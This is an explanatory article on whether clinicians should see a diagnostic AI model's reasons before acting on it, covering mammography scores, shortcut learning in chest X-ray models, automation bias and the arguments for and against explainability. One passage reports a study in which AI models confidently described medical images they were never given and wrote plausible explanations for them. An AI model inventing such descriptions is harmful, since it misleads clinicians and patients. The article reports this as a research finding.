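# Whether clinicians need to see a diagnostic model's reasons before acting on its output

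## What a diagnostic model shows the clinician

Computer-aided diagnosis (CAD) software analyses patient data, usually a medical image, and gives a clinician a mark, a score or a proposed diagnosis. Products exist for images such as mammograms (X-rays of the breast), chest X-rays, and CT scans of the lung and colon. Most recent products use neural networks, which compute an output from an image using millions of learned numbers, in a calculation no clinician could follow step by step.

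Many clinicians, researchers and lawmakers hold that nobody should act on a diagnostic model's output without seeing the reasons for it. Others hold that proof of good performance is enough, or that the available explanations mislead. The disagreement depends a good deal on what the clinician's screen shows, which varies from a single flag to a paragraph of text.

### Detecting, classifying and sorting

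The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews this software before it goes on sale and classifies it by task. Detection software marks parts of an image that may be abnormal, for instance by drawing a ring around a nodule on a lung scan. Diagnosis software assesses the finding, for instance by giving the probability that the nodule is malignant, or the type or stage of disease. Some products do both.

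A third group sorts the worklist, the queue of images waiting for a radiologist. FDA's *Product Classification* defines this triage software as giving no information from the image analysis except a flag. A radiologist who opens a scan that was moved up the queue therefore knows only that the software flagged it as urgent. Some software also takes images it classes as normal out of the queue, so no clinician reads them.

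The US federal regulation *Radiological computer-assisted diagnostic software for lesions suspicious of cancer* (eCFR) covers software that characterises suspected cancers, and it leaves diagnosis and patient management to the clinical user.

### From image to recall

*AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* (Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues, 2026) describes a 69-year-old woman who attended the German screening programme. A standard exam has two images of each breast, one taken from above and one at an angle. Two radiologists and Transpara, a commercial program from the Dutch company ScreenPoint Medical, each read her images separately.

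*Assessing the robustness of AI lesion risk scores at different exposure settings* (Alström, Bjerkén and colleagues, 2026) describes how the program scores an exam. The program searches the images for microcalcifications (tiny specks of calcium) and soft-tissue lesions, and combines its findings into suspicious regions. It gives each region a suspicion score from 1 to 100, which expresses the model's estimate of how likely disease is. The vendor's proprietary look-up table then converts the highest region score into an exam score from 1 to 10.

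In the version that the German sites used, a region score of 60 or more produces an exam score of 10. The program classed a region in the woman's left breast as a mass and scored it at 64, so her exam received a 10. Neither radiologist had rated the exam suspicious when reading it without the program's output. Under the study's rule, a score of 10 sent the exam to a consensus conference, where the two readers and a programme director looked at the images again, this time with the program's output. They described the finding as an architectural distortion, in which tissue looks pulled out of its usual pattern, rather than a mass. They recalled the woman for more imaging, and a tissue examination confirmed an invasive cancer.

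The software supplied the number, but people chose the threshold for acting on it and made the recall decision. They could have chosen a different threshold. *Performance of an Artificial Intelligence Support System on Screening Mammography Cases Proceeding to Stereotactic Biopsy*, which used a closely related version of the program on three-dimensional mammograms, gives the vendor's bands as low risk up to 42, intermediate from 43 to 74 and elevated from 75. A 64 would be intermediate under those bands.

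Han, Yun and colleagues (2025) explain in *Optimizing Artificial Intelligence Thresholds for Mammographic Lesion Detection* that a lower threshold catches more cancers but causes more false alarms, while a higher one reduces work but misses more cancers. One common rule, the Youden index, picks the threshold that maximizes sensitivity plus specificity. *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices* applies this rule first to all machines together and then to each make separately. The rule is convenient, but it ignores how many of the people tested are ill and does not account for how the harm of a missed cancer compares with that of a needless recall.

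### What the numbers mean

Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease who test positive, and specificity is the share of people without it who test negative. A patient who tests positive wants to know a third figure, the positive predictive value, which is the share of people with a positive result who have the disease. It depends heavily on how common the disease is.

*Frequency and characteristics of errors by artificial intelligence (AI) in reading screening mammography*, a systematic review, gives a cancer prevalence of 0.64 to 0.71% in the studies that counted only cancers found at screening. Suppose 1,000 women attend screening, 6 of them have cancer, and the model's sensitivity and specificity are both 90%.

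| | Cancer | No cancer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model flags the exam | 5.4 | 99.4 | 104.8 |
| Model does not flag it | 0.6 | 894.6 | 895.2 |
| Total | 6 | 994 | 1,000 |

The model flags about 105 women, and about 5 of them have cancer, so the positive predictive value is roughly 5% (5.4 divided by 104.8). Among the women without a flag, about 1 in 1,500 has cancer. If the same model, with the same sensitivity and specificity, were used in a clinic where 300 of every 1,000 patients had cancer, it would flag 270 of those 300 and 70 healthy patients, and the positive predictive value would be 79%. A radiologist who moves between the two settings ought to treat the same flag quite differently.

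A high score does not necessarily mean a high probability of cancer. According to *Results from a Swedish model-based analysis of the cost-effectiveness of AI-assisted digital mammography*, the vendor sets Transpara's exam scores so that each score from 1 to 10 covers about a tenth of exams. A 10 therefore places an exam in the most suspicious tenth. If 6 in 1,000 women have cancer, about 100 of the 1,000 would score 10, and about 94 of those would not have cancer even if all 6 women with cancer were among them.

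A model's output can be read as a probability only if the model is well calibrated, meaning that its predicted risks match what happens. Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019), in *Calibration*, give a practical test: among patients with an estimated risk of 10%, 10 in 100 should have the disease. Calibration is separate from discrimination, the ability to give sick patients higher scores than healthy ones. Discrimination is usually measured by the area under the curve (AUC), which equals the chance that a randomly chosen patient with the disease scores higher than a randomly chosen patient without it. Halving every risk estimate from a well-calibrated model would make it understate risk, but the ranking of patients, and therefore the AUC, would not change. Even if the software stays the same, a model developed where the disease was common may overstate the risk where it is rare.

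*Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024) recommends judging a medical model mainly on its discrimination, calibration and clinical utility (whether using it leads to better decisions on average). A model can have good discrimination but poor clinical utility.

### What the score leaves to the reader

A radiologist who sees only the exam score of 10 does not know which breast it concerns, or whether the suspicious region is a mass, a cluster of calcium specks or a fold of skin. An old surgical scar might account for the score. Transpara 1.7.1 does not use earlier exams, but the radiologist may have the mammogram from the last screening round and see that the spot has not changed in years. The clinic's machines and patients may also differ from those on which the vendor tested the program.

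The model may also have learned a shortcut, a cue that predicts the label in the training data but has nothing to do with the disease. If most of the cancers in the training set came from one hospital, and that hospital's machine printed a small tag in the corner of each image, a network could score well by finding the tag. A clinician could not tell from the number on the screen whether the network had relied on the tag or on signs of cancer.

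### What can accompany a score

In this field, an explanation commonly means anything shown with a model's output to explain why the model gave it. For the mammogram above, the explanation could take several forms.

A box or outline surrounds the suspicious region in the left breast. A heat map colours the whole image, with red where the pixels are supposed to have affected the score most and blue where they affected it least. Software usually computes the map after the model has produced the score. A display of similar past cases puts three older mammograms, each with its biopsy result, beside the new one. Named features use the radiologist's vocabulary, for example "mass, irregular shape, spiculated margin", where spiculated means that fine lines radiate from the edge. A written rationale puts such features into prose, for example by saying that the left breast contains an irregular mass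 with radiating lines, that this pattern is more typical of cancer than of a cyst, and that biopsy is advisable.

The last common addition is a confidence figure, which describes how reliable the patient's suspicion score is. The two are easy to confuse. A program might put suspicion at 64 and confidence at "low" because the image is blurred. Some systems use confidence to decide whether to show anything. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* reports on PRAIM, a German field study in which the software showed a prediction only when it could confidently classify an exam as normal or suspicious.

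A box on the image shows the radiologist where to look, who can then judge the spot by eye, but it doesn't explain why that spot scored 64 and the one beside it scored 20. A heat map usually has the same limit, because red over a lump could mean that the model responded to the lump's edge, density or position. Named features and written rationales do give a reason, and that reason can be wrong even when the location is right. In the German case, the program and the conference pointed to the same cancerous tissue, but the program labelled it a "mass" and the conference labelled it "architectural distortion".

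The explanations described so far are local, meaning that each concerns a single output. A global explanation describes how the model works in general, such as which features raise its scores across thousands of exams or which typical images it uses as a standard for each diagnosis. Similar cases can provide either kind of explanation. Three past mammograms chosen because they resemble the current one explain only the current output. If the model compares every new image with a fixed textbook example of each disease, those examples also show how it works in general.

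*Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* (Borra, Dey and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes models that are transparent by design from techniques for explaining opaque models afterwards. A short decision tree or a points system is transparent because the clinician can follow each step from input to output, and those steps are the explanation. A post hoc explanation comes from a second calculation that only approximates what influenced the output, so it may not be faithful to what the model used. For example, a fluent explanation could cite radiating lines in the image when the score came from the tag in the corner.

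### Following and rejecting advice

When a clinician receives advice from a model, the advice is right or wrong, and the clinician follows it or rejects it.

| | Clinician follows it | Clinician rejects it |
|---|---|---|
| Advice is right | Correct decision | Under-reliance |
| Advice is wrong | Over-reliance | Error avoided, if the clinician's own answer is right |

Automation bias is the tendency to favour a machine's suggestion over one's own judgment or contrary evidence. It is one cause of over-reliance. A radiologist who agrees with a model that wrongly calls a scan normal might have missed the cancer anyway. To tell whether automation bias caused the error, researchers need to know what the same clinician, or a comparable one, concludes without the model's output.

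The four outcomes combine into a simple formula. If p is the share of advice that is right, then

accuracy with advice = p × accuracy when the advice is right + (1 − p) × accuracy when it is wrong.

Suppose a diagnostic model's advice is right 90% of the time, and clinicians who see it are correct in 95% of cases when the advice is right and 40% when it is wrong. Their overall accuracy is 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.40, or 89.5%. Now suppose the model adds a persuasive explanation that raises the first figure to 97% and lowers the second to 20%. Overall accuracy barely changes, at 89.3%, but clinicians catch half as many of the model's errors. If the model were right only 75% of the time, the same explanation would lower accuracy from about 81% to about 78%.

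An explanation may raise clinicians' accuracy by g when the model's advice is right and lower it by l when the advice is wrong. If a fraction p of the advice is right, the explanation improves overall accuracy only if p × g is greater than (1 − p) × l. In the invented case, p would have to exceed 10/11, or about 91%. An experiment in which half the advice is wrong can therefore make an explanation look harmful even if it would be useful with a better model, and the reverse can also happen.

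The formula has limits. The two accuracy figures can shift when p does, because clinicians may grow warier of a model that errs often. Accuracy also gives a missed cancer and a false alarm equal weight. In the screening example, a reader who called every woman healthy would be 99.4% accurate but miss every cancer.

### Reading orders and kinds of study

The timing of the output can change what a clinician does with it. In the model-first order, also called concurrent reading, the clinician can see the marks and scores from the start. In the clinician-first order, the clinician reaches a conclusion alone, then sees the output and may revise that conclusion. FDA's *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022), a guidance document for makers of detection software, treats the two as different intended uses that call for different tests. The clinician-first order has an advantage for research because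 it records an unaided reading of every case and shows who changed their mind and in which direction. The German sites used a variant in which radiologists finished their readings unaided and saw the output only at the consensus conference.

Four kinds of study supply most of the evidence on explanations.

In a reader study, clinicians read a fixed set of cases with known answers under different conditions, for example with and without the software. When the same people read the same cases twice, the FDA recommends at least four weeks between sessions so that they don't remember the cases. Researchers can enrich the set with diseased cases, which gives precise comparisons from few cases. Finding 100 cancers in ordinary screening takes nearly 17,000 women, whereas an enriched set might need 200 exams. But according to the guidance, readers are likely to behave differently when disease is common.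 If sensitivity and specificity are 90% in both settings, a flag is right nine times in ten when half the cases are cancers, but only about one time in twenty in screening. Readers who learned to trust flags in the enriched set would therefore trust them too much in screening.

In a case-vignette experiment, researchers give clinicians short patient histories, often with an image, and advice prepared in advance. The researchers decide which advice is wrong and who sees which explanation. By assigning these at random, they can isolate the effect of the explanation, which is seldom possible with the other designs. But the advice may not come from a working model, the researchers choose its error rate, and no patient is harmed if a clinician answers carelessly.

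A clinical trial assigns real patients, or whole clinics, to care with or without the software. MASAI, a randomised trial of mammography screening that Lehnen and colleagues describe, used the software's score for each exam to decide whether one or two radiologists would read it, and also showed the radiologists the software's marks as decision support. Such a trial can show whether the whole arrangement finds more cancers or saves work, but it cannot separate the effect of the marks from that of the sorting unless it uses one without the other for some patients.

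In a field study, researchers observe the software in routine use. PRAIM covered more than 460,000 women, 119 radiologists and 12 screening sites, without the enrichment that distorts reader studies. But if the software is not assigned at random, the exams read with it may differ from those read without it, and researchers have to correct for the differences they know about.

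## The case for requiring reasons

Medical organisations, ethicists and some AI researchers hold that clinicians should see why a diagnostic model gave its output before they act on it. In June 2025 the American Medical Association adopted a policy that clinical AI tools should provide explanations that physicians can "interpret and act on". Under the policy, an independent third party, such as a regulator or a medical society, would decide whether a tool meets this standard. Amann, Blasimme and colleagues (2020) argue for much the same requirement on ethical grounds in *Explainability for artificial intelligence in healthcare*. In *Exploring trust factors in AI-healthcare integration*, Mertz, Toskovich and colleagues (2025) include explainability among the factors in clinicians' trust that they collected from earlier studies.

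### The argument in steps

The argument combines moral claims with claims that experiments can test.

1. The clinician answers for the decision (moral). The AMA's chief executive, John Whyte, said that AI "cannot replace physician judgment", according to Physicians Practice's *AMA adopts new policies to keep AI under physician oversight* (2026).
2. Models make errors that a score does not reveal (testable). Amann and colleagues expect even a fully validated system to make random errors, as well as systematic ones in patients unlike those in the training data.
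3. The clinician knows things the model does not (testable). For Wu (2026), in *Training Radiologists in the Age of AI*, much of a radiologist's value lies in "integrating images with clinical information".
4. Reasons let the clinician find the errors and combine the model's information with their own (testable). Amann and colleagues write that explanations help clinicians identify "false positives and false negatives more easily".
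5. Someone who answers for a decision should not act on advice without the means of checking it, where those means exist (moral). Failing to provide them, in the same paper's words, means "intentionally undermining a physician's capacity to control for possible misclassifications".
6. Therefore no clinician should act on a score without reasons. The paper calls explainability "an ethical prerequisite for systems supporting critical medical decision making".

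Clinicians' responsibility for their decisions does not by itself show that they need to see a model's reasons. A radiologist could justify recalling a patient by saying that the software finds nine in ten cancers and that a second set of images does little harm. The argument holds only if explanations also improve decisions about individual patients. If a persuasive explanation made clinicians miss more of a model's errors, their duty to check its advice would be a reason against showing the explanation.

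### A pneumonia model that picked up the hospital

Much of the evidence for hidden errors comes from chest X-rays. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) tested whether a model that did well at one hospital would do well at another. They used 158,323 images from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center, Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. The labels showed pneumonia in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images and about 1% of the others. Most Mount Sinai images came from inpatients too ill to travel to the radiology department, and the labels there also counted cases a radiologist had mentioned only as a possibility.

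A network trained on images from both NIH and Mount Sinai had an AUC of 0.931 on new images from the two hospitals combined, but 0.815 on images from Indiana. Its AUC was also lower on images from each training hospital alone, at 0.805 for Mount Sinai and 0.733 for NIH.

A model can have a higher AUC on a mix of two hospitals' patients than on either hospital's patients alone, because the AUC measures how often the model ranks a sick patient above a healthy one. In the mixed test set, about 74% of these pairs matched a sick patient from Mount Sinai with a healthy one from NIH. Ranking patients by hospital alone would get all of those pairs right. In about 25% of pairs, both patients came from the same hospital, and guessing would get half of those right, for a total of roughly 86%. Zech and colleagues tested this kind of ranking, without using the X-rays, and got an AUC of 0.861.

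They then trained a separate network to identify the hospital each image came from. It was right for more than 99.9% of images from NIH and Mount Sinai, so the images clearly contained that information. To test whether pneumonia models used it, the researchers built training sets of 20,000 patients, keeping the overall pneumonia rate at 5% but varying how the cases were divided between the two hospitals. When each hospital had a 5% rate, the model's AUC was 0.739 on the training hospitals and 0.732 in Indiana. When Mount Sinai had 9.9% and NIH 0.1%, the AUC rose to 0.899 on the training hospitals and fell to 0.641 in Indiana. This is better evidence than a heat map because the researchers changed the suspected cause and measured the effect.

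A radiologist looking at heat maps would probably not have noticed that a pneumonia score depended on which hospital took the image. Heat maps of the network that identified the hospital did highlight the metal token that technicians use to mark the patient's left or right side, and a radiologist might well distrust a pneumonia score if the token were highlighted. But the token was only one cue. When the researchers divided NIH images into 49 squares, an average of about 36 squares per image were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty. A heat map of a cue spread over most of the image could easily be mistaken for a map of diffuse lung disease.

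The problem also existed within a single hospital. A network could separate Mount Sinai's emergency patients from its inpatients without error. The two departments used machines from different manufacturers, and the emergency images had inverted colours and distinctive text. The researchers had access to the whole archive but noticed this only "after manual image review".

### COVID-19 models

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, several groups reported networks that detected the disease on chest X-rays with high accuracy. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2020; journal version 2021), DeGrave, Janizek and Lee rebuilt such networks to see what they had learned. The 408 positive images came from a collection that volunteers and researchers had assembled from journal figures and websites, while all the negative images came from the NIH. Any consistent difference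 between the two sources, even the style of the left/right marker, therefore predicted the label.

The networks lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain. DeGrave and colleagues then looked for the cause in three ways. First, they used heat maps, which often highlighted side markers, image edges and the diaphragm, as well as the lungs. Second, they trained generative networks to redraw negative images to resemble positive ones, and the reverse. These networks changed the cloudiness of the lungs, a real sign of disease, but also side markers and image borders.

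Finally, the team edited the X-rays by hand. Swapping the side markers between a positive and a negative image raised the log odds of COVID-19 for the negative one by 13.85, which multiplies the odds by about a million. As a control, the team swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size, and only about four had a larger effect.

In this case, a reader with a heat map might have spotted the shortcut. In one positive image, the map highlighted only the diaphragm, where radiologists do not routinely look for COVID-19. In other images it also highlighted the lungs, which would have looked reassuring. Janizek told the Allen School (2021), the University of Washington's computer science school, that "Problems only become clear once you look at many images". DeGrave added that clinical use of these models was probably "rare or nonexistent".

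The paper concludes that explainable AI should be a prerequisite for clinical use. It argues that testing at new hospitals is not enough because some shortcuts work everywhere. A network can tell a patient's sex from an X-ray at any hospital, and if more men than women have the disease, sex will help it score well even if it detects no sign of illness. Developers and hospitals therefore have good reason to inspect a model before they use it. Developers have also caught errors by reading a model's rules, as when one model rated pneumonia patients with asthma as low-risk. But the paper's findings came from comparing thousands of images and running generative networks that took about a week each to train. They are much weaker evidence of what a radiologist could find in a few minutes from one patient's heat map.

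The case for explanations at the workstation is stronger when the shortcut is a single visible object. Zech and colleagues give the example of pneumothorax, or air trapped around the lung. Doctors treat it with a chest tube, so many training images of the condition contain one, and a model may learn to detect the tube. In an emergency department, it could then miss the condition in patients who do not yet have a tube. A radiologist who saw a heat map centred on the tube would recognise the mistake at once.

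### Shortcuts in current models

The networks in these studies are old and small by today's standards, but shortcuts have persisted in newer ones. In *RoentMod*, Cooke, Jung and colleagues (2025) built a tool that edits a real chest X-ray to add a chosen disease while leaving the rest of the anatomy largely unchanged. They added one disease to each of a set of X-rays without abnormal findings, then checked whether a model's scores for other diseases also rose.

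Adding an unrelated disease to an image affected its rankings for other diseases in all four models tested, including ELIXR-B and Ark+, two foundation models (large models trained on broad data for many tasks). In ELIXR-B, it raised the image's ranking for pneumonia or for fluid in the lungs by 58 to 75 percentile points. Ark+ was less affected, but adding a lung mass still raised the image's ranking for every other condition by 20 to 58 points. The models seem to have learned partly that sick people tend to have several conditions at once.

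Some of the increases may have been correct, because the editing tool often enlarged the heart when the researchers had asked for a different disease. A model that then reported an enlarged heart was right. But the effect largely disappeared when Cooke and colleagues trained a model on edited images alongside real ones, which suggests that much of it came from shortcuts and that developers can reduce it.

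Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026), in *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, examined a model trained on medical images paired with text. They attached 17 simple classifiers to successive layers of its image-processing network to see where each prediction formed. The final classifiers had a high AUC but poor calibration, and shortcuts seemed to emerge at different depths, so a developer who checked only one layer could miss some.

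Better data can help prevent shortcuts. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts*, a 2023 study using networks built to detect one shortcut each, reports sharpness and contrast shortcuts in a public COVID-19 dataset assembled by computer scientists, but not in three datasets curated by medical professionals. If developers can remove shortcuts with better-curated data, clinicians will have fewer errors to find.

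Models that write their reasons in prose raise a harder problem for the argument. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked leading general-purpose models of late 2025 about images without attaching them. On average, the models confidently described the missing images more than 60% of the time. The researchers also trained a small text-only model on a chest X-ray benchmark's questions, without the X-rays. On held-out questions, it beat every leading model tested, and it beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. Its explanations were comparable to the reference explanations and sometimes indistinguishable from them.

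This supports the claim that a model with a serious fault can still test well, but it also counts against the claim that reasons expose such faults. A clinician who asked this model for its reasons would have received convincing descriptions of an X-ray it had never processed.

### What the clinician can add

A chest X-ray alone cannot settle a diagnosis of pneumonia. Zech and colleagues point out that the patient must also have suggestive symptoms, which their model had no information about. But whether a clinician has more information than a given model depends on the product, and the advantage shrinks as developers add medical records and earlier scans to the input.

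When the clinician does know more than the model, combining that knowledge with the model's output can lead to error if the model's reasons are hidden. DeGrave gave the Allen School the example of a system that detects from an X-ray that a patient is elderly and raises its estimate because the disease is more common in older people. Suppose the odds of disease are 1 to 9 before the test, the signs in the lungs triple them, and old age doubles them. The correct odds are 6 to 9, a probability of 40%. If the model has already accounted for age and the physician, unaware of this, doubles the odds again, the estimate rises to 57%. An explanation that listed age among the reasons would prevent the error.

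Explanations may also reveal where a clinician and a model disagree. Conti (2026), in *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias*, describes a radiologist who notices faint lines radiating from a breast lesion but drops the concern when the software gives a low score. A biopsy later finds an invasive cancer. If the software had listed "smooth margin" among its reasons, the radiologist could have checked that against the image. The case is an illustration, though, and the radiologist might have deferred to the software about the margin too.

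Amann and colleagues accept that explanations will mostly help with systematic errors, such as those in a group of patients missing from the training data. Random errors are much harder to identify. They also say that physicians will rarely have time to work out in depth why a model disagrees with them. They use this to argue that a bare output is not enough, but it is also a problem for explanations, which take time to read.

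### Obeying or ignoring the tool

A council report behind the AMA policy warned that unexplained output removes the clinician's training and expertise from the decision, and that clinicians "may feel compelled to act upon" information they cannot assess. Amann and colleagues fear that physicians could become "slaves to the tool's output" to avoid legal trouble. Suppose a radiologist thinks a mammogram is normal, but the model gives it a very high score. With no reasons to examine, the radiologist seems able only to obey or ignore the model.

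In practice, the radiologist can usually look at the image again, find the previous exam, ask a colleague or order an ultrasound.

A score can also change a clinician's estimate without settling the diagnosis. If a model has a sensitivity and specificity of 90%, a flag multiplies the odds of disease by nine, so a physician who had put the chance at 5% should now put it at about 32%. This calculation holds only if the flag adds information that the physician has not already counted, which is hard to know without some idea of what the model used.

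The warning applies more strongly when a clinician cannot independently check the model's output, for example when it predicts disease from a pattern that no human reader can see. But a heat map would be of little use there either, because the radiologist could see which pixels influenced the prediction but could not tell whether they should have.

### Telling the patient why

Patients also have a claim to the model's reasons. A patient should understand what a procedure involves and its risks before agreeing to it. Amann and colleagues argue that a doctor who relied on an opaque model could not answer a patient who later asked how the recommendation came about. The council report behind the AMA policy adds that a company's wish to protect its intellectual property should not override a patient's right to transparency.

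How much explanation this requires is less clear. Amann and colleagues compare it with MRI, where patients need to know the core principles and the risks but not every detail. They say a physician should at least be able to explain the software's inputs and outputs, and how it learned from examples. None of this requires an explanation of the individual output. A woman recalled after screening might find it more useful to hear that about 1 in 20 women with the same result turn out to have cancer, and that the next step is more imaging.

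A recalled patient may ask what the doctor saw. A radiologist who saw something can describe it, whatever the model did. If the recall rested on the model's score alone, an honest answer is that the software flagged the exam and nobody can say exactly why. Some patients would reasonably find that unsatisfactory, particularly before a biopsy or an operation. An explanation that misrepresented how the model reached its score would make things worse, because the doctor would unknowingly give the patient a false account.

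### Laboratory tests and colleagues' opinions

Doctors already act on much that they cannot fully explain. A physician treats a patient for high potassium without knowing why the blood sample gave that exact reading, and a family doctor acts on a radiologist's report without knowing how the radiologist recognised the pattern. If this is acceptable, it is hard to see why software should meet a higher standard.

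Amann and colleagues respond to the point about laboratory tests by distinguishing, in effect, between global and local explanations. Laboratory tests have a global explanation, because their chemistry is known, but no local one. For AI, they would accept a global explanation in some uses but require a local one where the risk to patients is higher.

Understanding the chemistry behind a test helps people work out how it fails. Blood cells that burst in the tube release potassium and raise the reading, so laboratories check for burst cells. Nobody has a comparable list of the ways a neural network fails, and the Mount Sinai researchers learned about the inverted colours only afterwards. Explanations of individual outputs might partly make up for the lack of a list. Researchers could also build one by testing the model across enough hospitals, machines and patients.

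A doctor can call the radiologist and ask whether a shadow on a scan might be an old scar. The radiologist has similar training, can look again and shares responsibility for the answer. People do not always describe their own reasoning accurately, so the call is useful mostly because the radiologist looks again. A heat map does not provide this second look. Software that answers questions in writing might, if its answers depended on the image.

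The reply to the laboratory comparison weakens the original conclusion because it allows clinicians to act on some scores without seeing reasons for the individual result. Amann and colleagues also accept good performance as sufficient where no explanation is possible. That exception is awkward because it exempts the models that people understand least from the requirement for reasons.

The American College of Radiology (ACR), which represents radiologists, has supported explanations without strictly requiring them. In 2025 it backed a resolution at the American Medical Association calling for transparency in how models make decisions, but delegates did not adopt it because existing policies covered the subject, according to Radiology Business' *ACR pushes for better explainability of how AI algorithms work* (2025). The following year the ACR approved a practice parameter, or guidance for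 its members, written with the Society for Imaging Informatics in Medicine. In it, the two groups expect users to understand how a model works, its limitations and how to assess the validity of its output, but they only encourage manufacturers to supply explanations. A radiologist could therefore follow the guidance and still act on a score that came with no reasons.

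## The case for relying on tested performance

Doctors have often used treatments that nobody could explain. They prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it relieved pain, and they have used lithium to stabilise mood for decades although its mechanism is still uncertain. The philosopher Alex John London drew on this history in the *Hastings Center Report* in 2019 to argue that clinicians need proof of a diagnostic model's accuracy more than they need its reasons.

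### Plausible theories that failed

London argues that medicine rarely has the nearly complete knowledge of causes that lets a structural engineer explain why a bridge will hold, and that plausible explanations have harmed patients. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed that removing as much breast tissue as possible would make cancer less likely to return, but clinical trials showed that this was false. In another trial, researchers gave large doses of beta-carotene and retinol to people at high risk of lung cancer, but stopped early because the treated group had more cancer and more deaths than the control group.

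Clinicians' own judgment is also partly opaque. A doctor who adjusts a treatment for a patient unlike those in the trials often can't say exactly what the adjustment is based on. London adds that patients are harmed when a hospital picks a less accurate model because it is easier to follow. He calls a blanket preference for simpler models "a lethal prejudice" unless there is evidence of a benefit that makes up for this harm.

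Critics often cite the model that rated pneumonia patients with asthma as low-risk. Hospitals sent those patients straight to intensive care, which lowered their death rate, so the model had correctly predicted deaths under usual care. London thinks the mistake would be to use that prediction to decide who needs care. But an ordinary accuracy test on the same hospitals' records would have confirmed the prediction, and the developers noticed the problem by reading a model's rules. London's position therefore depends on testing a model for the exact decision it will inform.

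### Reliability as grounds for belief

Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, ask what could justify a physician's belief in an output that nobody can trace. They first raise a problem with post hoc explanations. Suppose a network classifies a skin lesion, and a second program lists the mole's size, shape and colour as the network's reasons. The physician then needs grounds for believing that the second program describes the network correctly, and the second program may be just as opaque. This objection is weaker against transparent models such as short decision trees.

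Their alternative is computational reliabilism, which Durán and the philosopher Nico Formanek first developed for computer simulations. On this view, people are justified in believing a result if the process that produced it gives trustworthy results most of the time. More formally, the next results are more likely to be trustworthy if a reliable process produced the earlier ones than if an unreliable process got them right by luck.

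Four kinds of evidence can show that a process is reliable. Developers compare its output with known solutions and experimental data. They check whether a result reflects the core of the model or an artefact of how they built it. They look at its record of successes and failures in use, and ask experts to judge it. None of this requires anyone to follow the calculation. The formal condition is only comparative, though, and doesn't set how reliable a model must be before a physician should believe it.

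Durán and Jongsma also distinguish believing a prediction from deciding how to act on it. Suppose a reliable model predicts that a premature baby is at increased risk of a dangerous infection. One physician gives antibiotics immediately, while another waits for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects. Both accept the prediction and put safety first. An explanation of the prediction would not settle their disagreement, which is about how to weigh the harm of infection against the harm of side effects.

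In a published reply, *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021) found some of these arguments compelling but still saw "reasons for fear". The original paper says that trust in a model does not require transparency, but later calls transparency necessary, although not sufficient, for establishing reliability. These claims are in tension, but both can hold if developers use explanations to check a model and clinicians then rely on the results.

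### What a heat map leaves to the viewer

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam argued in *The Lancet Digital Health* in 2021 that explanations of single cases give false reassurance and that clinicians should rely on thorough validation instead. A heat map shows where the model responded, but the viewer has to supply the reason, a problem they call the interpretability gap.

Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025) try to answer the argument in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, but they accept that nobody can tell what a model recognised in a highlighted area of an image. A radiologist will naturally assume the model had the same reason a radiologist would have had for highlighting it, and may then feel that the model has confirmed that reason. Babic and colleagues called the result "ersatz understanding" in *Science*, according to Health Exec's *Explainable AI’s pros ‘not what they appear’*.

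Ghassemi had made a related point in a 2020 talk. According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Trust and accuracy*, she cited an experiment in which people caught fewer obvious errors when a model showed its formula than when it gave no explanation. She thought explanations were useful for auditing a model for bias, but that doctors need to know when a model is likely to be wrong, for instance because its training data included few patients like the one in front of them.

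Cinà and colleagues reply that the gap mostly affects images. In a health record, each input has a clear meaning. If an explanation highlights a patient's glucose level, the doctor can judge whether that level should matter and check it for typing errors. This is a good reply for models that use records, but most of the products described so far analyse images.

### What testing has to include

London compares a model's approved use to a drug's indication, the condition for which doctors may prescribe it. The developer should name the decision the model supports and show that the model is accurate for that decision.

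The tests need to include data from hospitals that did not supply the training data. The pneumonia network trained at two hospitals did markedly worse on images from Indiana. Durán and Jongsma cite IBM's Watson for Oncology, whose reliability differed between a New York cancer centre and a Copenhagen hospital. London also wants developers to look for conditions under which accuracy breaks down, such as a different scanner or a blurred image.

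Results should be reported by patient group as well as overall. This partly answers DeGrave's objection that some shortcuts, such as a patient's sex, work at every hospital. A model that relied only on sex would do no better than chance at ranking sick patients above healthy ones among men alone or women alone. The check works only for shortcuts that someone has thought of and recorded in the data.

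The next step is a prospective trial, in which clinicians use the model on new patients and researchers compare the outcomes with those of usual care. A test on stored images can show how often the model is right, but not whether clinicians make better decisions with it.

Monitoring has to continue after release, because hospitals replace scanners and patient populations change. Ghassemi warned that a new disease could make a model's predictions wrong before anyone updated the model. Missed cancers may take years to discover, so a hospital also needs earlier signs of a problem. If the share of exams that a model flags doubled in the month after a new scanner arrived, staff would have reason to investigate before they knew any patient's outcome.

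### A 90% model that fails a small group

Suppose a developer tests a model on 1,000 patients. Fifty have a metal implant visible in the image, and the training data contained few such patients.

| Patients | Number | Correct results | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No implant | 950 | 874 | 92% |
| Implant | 50 | 26 | 52% |
| All | 1,000 | 900 | 90% |

The model is 90% accurate overall, but its accuracy is 92% for patients without implants and 52% for patients with them. Only 5% of the patients behind that overall figure have implants, so it would still be 87.4% if the model were wrong about every one of them. At a specialist clinic where 80% of patients have implants, the model would be right 60% of the time (0.2 × 92% + 0.8 × 52%).

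Reporting accuracy by group exposes the problem only if each group is large enough. With 50 patients in a group, the true accuracy could plausibly be from about 38% to 66%, which is still clearly worse than 92%. A test on 200 patients would include about 10 with implants. If the model were right about 5 of them, its true accuracy for that group could be from about 20% to 80%.

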